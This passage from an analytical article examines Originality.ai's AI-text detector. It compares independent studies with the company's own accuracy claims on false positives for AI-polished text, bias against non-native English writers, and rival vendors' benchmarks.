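
| Model that polished the text | Words replaced at "10%" | Articles flagged | Words replaced at "75%" | Articles flagged |
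|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% | | |
| Mistral | 21% | 88% | 46% | 93% |
| Gemma-3 | 38% | 88% | 58% | 95% |
| Qwen-3 | 47% | 82% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 77% | 55% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 51% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 18% | 40% | 56% | 79% |
| Llama 4 | 21% | 29% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 26% |
| Llama 3 | 24% | 24% | 51% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 10% | 48% | 29% |

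Almohaimeed and colleagues accept that Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Kimi K2 changed too much at the 10% setting for the edits to count as minor polishing, but they still use Gemma-3's 88% in their abstract. Mistral's 88% is better evidence, although Mistral also edited more than "10%" suggests.

The amount of editing only partly explains which articles the detector flagged. Mistral, GPT-4o and Llama 4 all replaced about a fifth of the words, yet the detector flagged 88%, 77% and 29% of their articles. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced nearly half the words at the 75% setting, and the detector still passed 71% of the results. The detector may be recognising the writing patterns of particular models, and Almohaimeed and colleagues suspect that its training data included little or no Arabic text by Claude.

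For all ten models, the figures for Originality.ai are identical at the 10% and 25% settings, even though most of the models changed noticeably more text at 25%. This may be a copying error, in which case the figures for the 10% setting could belong to the 25% one. The paper doesn't name the version of the detector, and results in Arabic may not carry over to English. Read cautiously, the results suggest that Originality.ai can usually flag a human article after moderate AI editing, and that the risk depends heavily on which AI model did the editing.

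### Whether a flag on AI-polished text is an error

Almohaimeed and colleagues count every flag on an AI-polished article as a false positive, which is right if the question is who wrote the article. It also fits the company's explanation, at the time of Chemaya and Martin's study, that its score was the likelihood that AI wrote the text. A person wrote the *Management Science* abstracts and GPT-3.5 corrected them, so a score near 100% is wrong by that definition.

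The company could answer that it meant Turbo for customers who wanted no AI text at all. For a publisher that forbids its writers to use any AI, a flag on an article whose grammar was corrected by ChatGPT is a correct detection.

This defence does not explain the detector's results for Claude in the Arabic study. A detector for customers who allow no AI should catch AI editing whichever model did it, but this one passed most of the articles that Claude had polished, even at the highest setting. No single definition of an error makes both sets of results look good, because the results for Mistral and GPT-4o are bad if the detector is meant to identify who wrote the text, and the results for Claude are bad if it is meant to identify any use of AI.

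Many people who read a detector's score also want to know whether the writer broke a rule. Chemaya and Martin surveyed 271 academics, mostly economists, and found that 52% thought authors should report using ChatGPT to rewrite text, 22% thought they should report using it to fix grammar, and 5% thought they should report using Word to fix grammar. The publisher Elsevier let authors use AI to improve language and readability if they disclosed it. An author could follow this rule and still get a score that looks like proof that a machine wrote the paper.

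Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, make a similar distinction for medical journals. They regard light editing as acceptable and heavy editing as a grey area, and they are most suspicious of AI that produces new text or ideas. They did not test Originality.ai, but two of the three detectors they tested gave higher average scores as the amount of AI work increased. Across 30 articles, ZeroGPT's average was 7% for human introductions, 20% after light editing, 43% after heavy editing and 93% for text that was entirely AI-written. Single scores varied a lot, but the averages suggest that a detector's scores can rise with the amount of AI work.

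Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could allow tools like Grammarly by setting a very low limit on false positives, because the resulting high threshold would seldom flag light AI help. Chemaya and Martin's results are evidence against this for the version of Originality.ai they tested. If a quarter of the grammar-corrected abstracts score near the maximum, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would also miss most AI-written text.

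## How Originality.ai has cited, extended and disputed the tests

In an independent test, people outside the company choose the texts, run the detector, set the threshold and calculate the scores. Whoever does each job has some room to improve the result. In Jabarian and Imas's test, for example, the same detector caught 63% of Claude Opus 4's texts at one threshold and 99% at another. A company can also run its own detector on many sets of texts and publish only the best scores.

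RAID's original test and the one by Jabarian and Imas both meet this standard. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict, so the companies in effect set the thresholds, but without knowing which texts Epoch AI would choose.

Gillham agrees that accuracy claims need evidence. In *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It*, he cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 settlement with Workado, the company behind Content at Scale. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but according to the commission's complaint, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text.

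### The Arabic study

In November 2025 Originality.ai said in a press release that it ranked first for accuracy among 18 detectors in a "peer-reviewed academic study". The main finding of that study, by Almohaimeed and colleagues, is that detectors often misclassify AI-polished human articles as AI text.

Originality.ai did come first, with an overall accuracy of 96%, compared with 83% for the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4. But the researchers tested 14 detectors in total, of which ten were general language models asked to judge the articles and four were commercial products. Someone at the company probably read the abstract's phrase "14 Large Language models (LLMs) and commercial AI detectors" as 14 models plus the four products. The company's *AI Detection Accuracy Studies* gives the correct total.

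The release cites a preprint and names no journal. Researchers can post preprints online without peer review, and the funding note in this one still has "XXX" in place of a grant number.

The company also claimed the lowest false positive rate, which is true only among the commercial products. GPT-4o flagged 0.8% of the human articles and DeepSeek 3.1 flagged 3.1%, while Originality.ai flagged 8%. Neither would be a good replacement for Originality.ai, since both missed about 85% of the AI articles.

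The release says that all 18 detectors had "slight performance drops" on polished text, but only eight took that test, and Originality.ai's drop was large. It passed 92% of the original human articles as human, but only 12% of those that Mistral or Gemma-3 had lightly polished. The company calls this sensitivity a strength and the mark of a "high-precision detector". But if the detector is meant to identify who wrote an article, every polished human article it flags is a false positive, which lowers its precision.

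### The list of favourable studies

*AI Detection Accuracy Studies* summarises 17 studies and describes Originality.ai as consistently the most accurate detector. In *An Empirical Study of AI-Generated Text Detection Tools*, Originality.ai caught 5,547 of 5,790 AI texts (95.8%) and flagged 94 of 5,790 human texts as AI (1.6%). But the company itself reports that GPTZero did better in a 2026 test on 120 dentistry manuscripts, classifying 119 correctly to Originality.ai's 117.

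The main problem is that the column of "accuracy" figures at the top of the page mixes several measures. RAID's 85% is a detection rate, and the figure for a study of conference abstracts is an average score. The company lists 100% for a Spanish study, but that figure covers only the AI texts. The detector also flagged 3 of the study's 30 human texts as AI, while GPTZero flagged one.

A reader could easily miss a high false positive rate in the entry for a 2024 study of student essays at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The company reports an accuracy of 91%, a precision of 85% and a detection rate of 100%, and these three numbers are enough to work out the missing one. Let $A$ be the number of AI essays, $H$ the number of human essays and $FP$ the number of human essays flagged. Then

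$$\frac{A}{A+FP} = 0.85 \quad\Rightarrow\quad FP \approx 0.176A$$

$$\frac{FP}{A+H} = 0.09 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \approx 0.96A$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{H} \approx 18\%$$

The detector flagged roughly one in five or six essays that students had written themselves. Because the company rounded its figures, the true rate could be between about 16% and 22%.

Originality.ai reports that its detector was 100% accurate on unaltered texts and 88% to 100% accurate on translated ones in *Testing the Limits*, a 2026 study of nine detectors. The company gives no figure for the texts that the researchers paraphrased with QuillBot.

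The newest entries matter most to current customers because they cover model 5.0. The model detected 431 of 480 humanized texts (89.8%) in HumanizerBench and 528 of 550 (96.0%) in HumanizerEval, two outside benchmarks from autumn 2026. The company reports no false positive rate for either, so it is unclear how much human writing the model would flag at the same settings.

The list reasonably leaves out the comparison by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, which did not include Originality.ai. It also leaves out a critical Stanford study that tested the detector and that the company disputes elsewhere.

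### Results on other researchers' texts

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on 72 human-written abstracts from nine academic journals, all from 2021 or earlier, and 144 AI-written abstracts. ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each wrote a new abstract for every title.

Pratama's peer-reviewed study did not test Originality.ai. The company later ran the same texts through its Lite and Turbo models and announced the results under the title *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*.

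The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the average score for human-written abstracts that ChatGPT or Gemini had edited for clarity.

| Detector | Human abstracts flagged (of 72) | AI abstracts missed (of 144) | Overall accuracy | Average score, AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai Lite | 2 | 1 | 98.6% | 81.6% |
| GPTZero | 0 | 4 | 98.1% | 37.7% |
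| Originality.ai Turbo | 5 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| ZeroGPT | 12 | 65 | 64.4% | 20.9% |
| DetectGPT | 23 | 75 | 54.6% | 52.4% |

Originality.ai's Lite model classified one more of the 216 abstracts correctly than GPTZero did, and GPTZero classified one more correctly than Originality.ai's Turbo model. A journal editor worried about false accusations would prefer GPTZero, which flagged no human abstracts. Originality.ai used the correct accuracy for GPTZero instead of the 97.2% in Pratama's table, which doesn't match the error counts.

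The company presents the high scores on AI-edited abstracts as another success. Pratama counts a score of 100% on such a text as an error, because a person wrote the abstract and the AI only improved it. Turbo averaged 97.1% on these abstracts, so it must have scored at least 94% of them above 50%. If more than 6% had scored 50% or below, the average would have been under 97% even if all the rest had scored 100%.

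By the same reasoning, Lite gave at least 63% of them a score above 50%. That is a poor result for a model meant to allow light AI editing, unless ChatGPT and Gemini changed much more than Grammarly would.

Originality.ai produced these results using independent data. Pratama chose the texts, so the company could not pick easy ones. But the texts were already public, and the company chose the models, ran them, calculated the scores and decided to publish the results.

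The company's other extensions involve similar choices. In one, it compared its AI Allowance model with Pangram on 2,056 academic abstracts from another group's dataset. It excluded all humanized text and used older Pangram results that the group had released. Originality.ai caught 99.6% of the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts and Pangram caught 84.7%, but Originality.ai flagged 7 of the 228 human-written abstracts and Pangram flagged none. Most of the gap in detection rates came from the AI-edited abstracts. Without them, the two were less than a point apart on F1, a score that combines the detection rate with precision.

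In *AI Detection in Arabic*, Originality.ai claims to match or beat a detector built by researchers at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals. That detector had to attribute each text to a person or one of four AI models, while Originality.ai had the easier task of separating AI text from human text. Originality.ai's false positive rates, 1.1% on academic abstracts and 4.4% on social media posts, are more informative than the comparison.

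*AI Detection Accuracy Studies* labels all three as extensions. *Why AI Detection Matters and How to Measure It* lists Pratama's study and the King Fahd study among third-party tests, so a reader would naturally assume the researchers had tested Originality.ai.

### Essays by non-native English writers

Originality.ai has also disputed negative findings. When OpenAI stated in 2023 that no detector had proved reliable, Originality.ai replied with its own data in a press release, *OpenAI Says AI Detectors Not Effective* (2023). It replied at greater length to a study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University.

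Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written (Times Higher Education, *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*, 2023). One of the researchers told Tech & Learning that most of the detectors flagged under 10% of essays by American eighth-graders (*AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research*).

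All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays (19.8%). If their errors had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged the same essay no more than about 3% of the time ($0.613^7$), so they were probably reacting to the same features. Vocabulary is one likely cause, because many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and phrases.

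Originality.ai was one of the seven, and the company says the researchers used version 1.1. The 48% to 76% range that Fortune reported for non-native writers appears to come from this study. If so, Originality.ai wrongly flagged between 44 and 69 of the 91 essays.

In *Are AI Checkers Biased Against Non-Native English Speakers?*, Gillham calls the study flawed and objects that 91 essays from a student forum are too few and too narrow a sample. The essays may well not represent other learners' writing, but chance can't explain the result. Even if Originality.ai flagged only 44 of them, its true rate of flagging essays like these was probably at least 38%.

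He also points out that eighth-graders differ from TOEFL candidates in age and education. This is a fair criticism of the claim of bias, which depends on comparing the two groups, but the flags on the TOEFL essays were still wrong. He also objects that the detectors did not flag essays polished by GPT-4. He treats this as a flaw in the study, but it is a finding about the detectors.

His best objection is that version 1.1 was out of date. He reports that version 1.4 caught all the AI texts in the study's data. But the dispute is about the 91 human essays, and he gives no separate false positive rate for them. He says only that version 2.0 was right nearly 100% of the time across all the datasets, human texts included.

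The company also ran a test on 1,607 essays written for IELTS, another English exam. The detector flagged 81 (5.0%). Gillham concludes that the detector is not biased and that the Stanford findings are invalid, but the test supports neither conclusion. It had no comparison group of native speakers, which a test for bias needs. The same article puts the detector's general false positive rate below 2.5%, so by the company's figures it flagged English learners at least twice as often as human writers overall. The kind of text may account for some of that difference.

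A low rate for a newer version on other essays also doesn't refute a high rate for version 1.1. Probably the detector was bad at such essays in early 2023 and has since improved greatly.

Gillham cites a later study that found no bias against non-native speakers, but the researchers tested detectors they had built themselves. He also writes that Originality.ai is not for academic use, and that the company would train on more TOEFL essays "to avoid this problem" if it ever released an academic model. The company released an academic model in September 2025.

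Later evidence is limited but more encouraging. In *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI content detectors in academic contexts* (2026), Originality.ai correctly classified 44 of 48 texts by students learning English at Sultan Qaboos University and all 48 BBC news articles. If the four errors were distributed at random among the 96 texts, all four would be in student texts about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy. Any difference could also have other causes, since journalists differ from students in much more than their first language.

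When the company ran Turbo on Pratama's abstracts, Turbo flagged as AI-written 1 of the 36 by authors in non-English-speaking countries and 4 of the 36 by authors in English-speaking ones. These results show no sign of bias against the first group, but published academics don't represent students well.

### Rival companies' tests

Originality.ai's competitors also publish tests that they win. Emi and Spero (2024) report a false positive rate of 9.24% for Originality.ai in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. Both work for Pangram, which came first in their benchmark of 1,976 documents with an accuracy of 99%. They chose the texts, ran the detectors and calculated the scores, so their figure for Originality.ai deserves the same caution as Originality.ai's own figures.

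Jabarian and Imas measured a far lower rate, but they used different texts and probably a newer version of Originality.ai, so their result doesn't prove Emi and Spero wrong. Both tests ranked Pangram first.

GPTZero cites its RAID results in calling itself the most accurate commercial detector, although it acknowledges that SpeedAI, a detector aimed at the Chinese market, did better on RAID. GPTZero also says it beats Originality.ai, Copyleaks and Pangram on its own benchmarks.

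Originality.ai has also made it easier for outsiders to check its claims. In August 2023 it released an open-source tool for testing detectors and a set of test texts, and it offers to support studies by academics, journalists or anyone else. In *Originality.ai is the Most Accurate AI Detector According to an Extensive Study*, Gillham reported both his detector's first place and the two character edits that defeated it.
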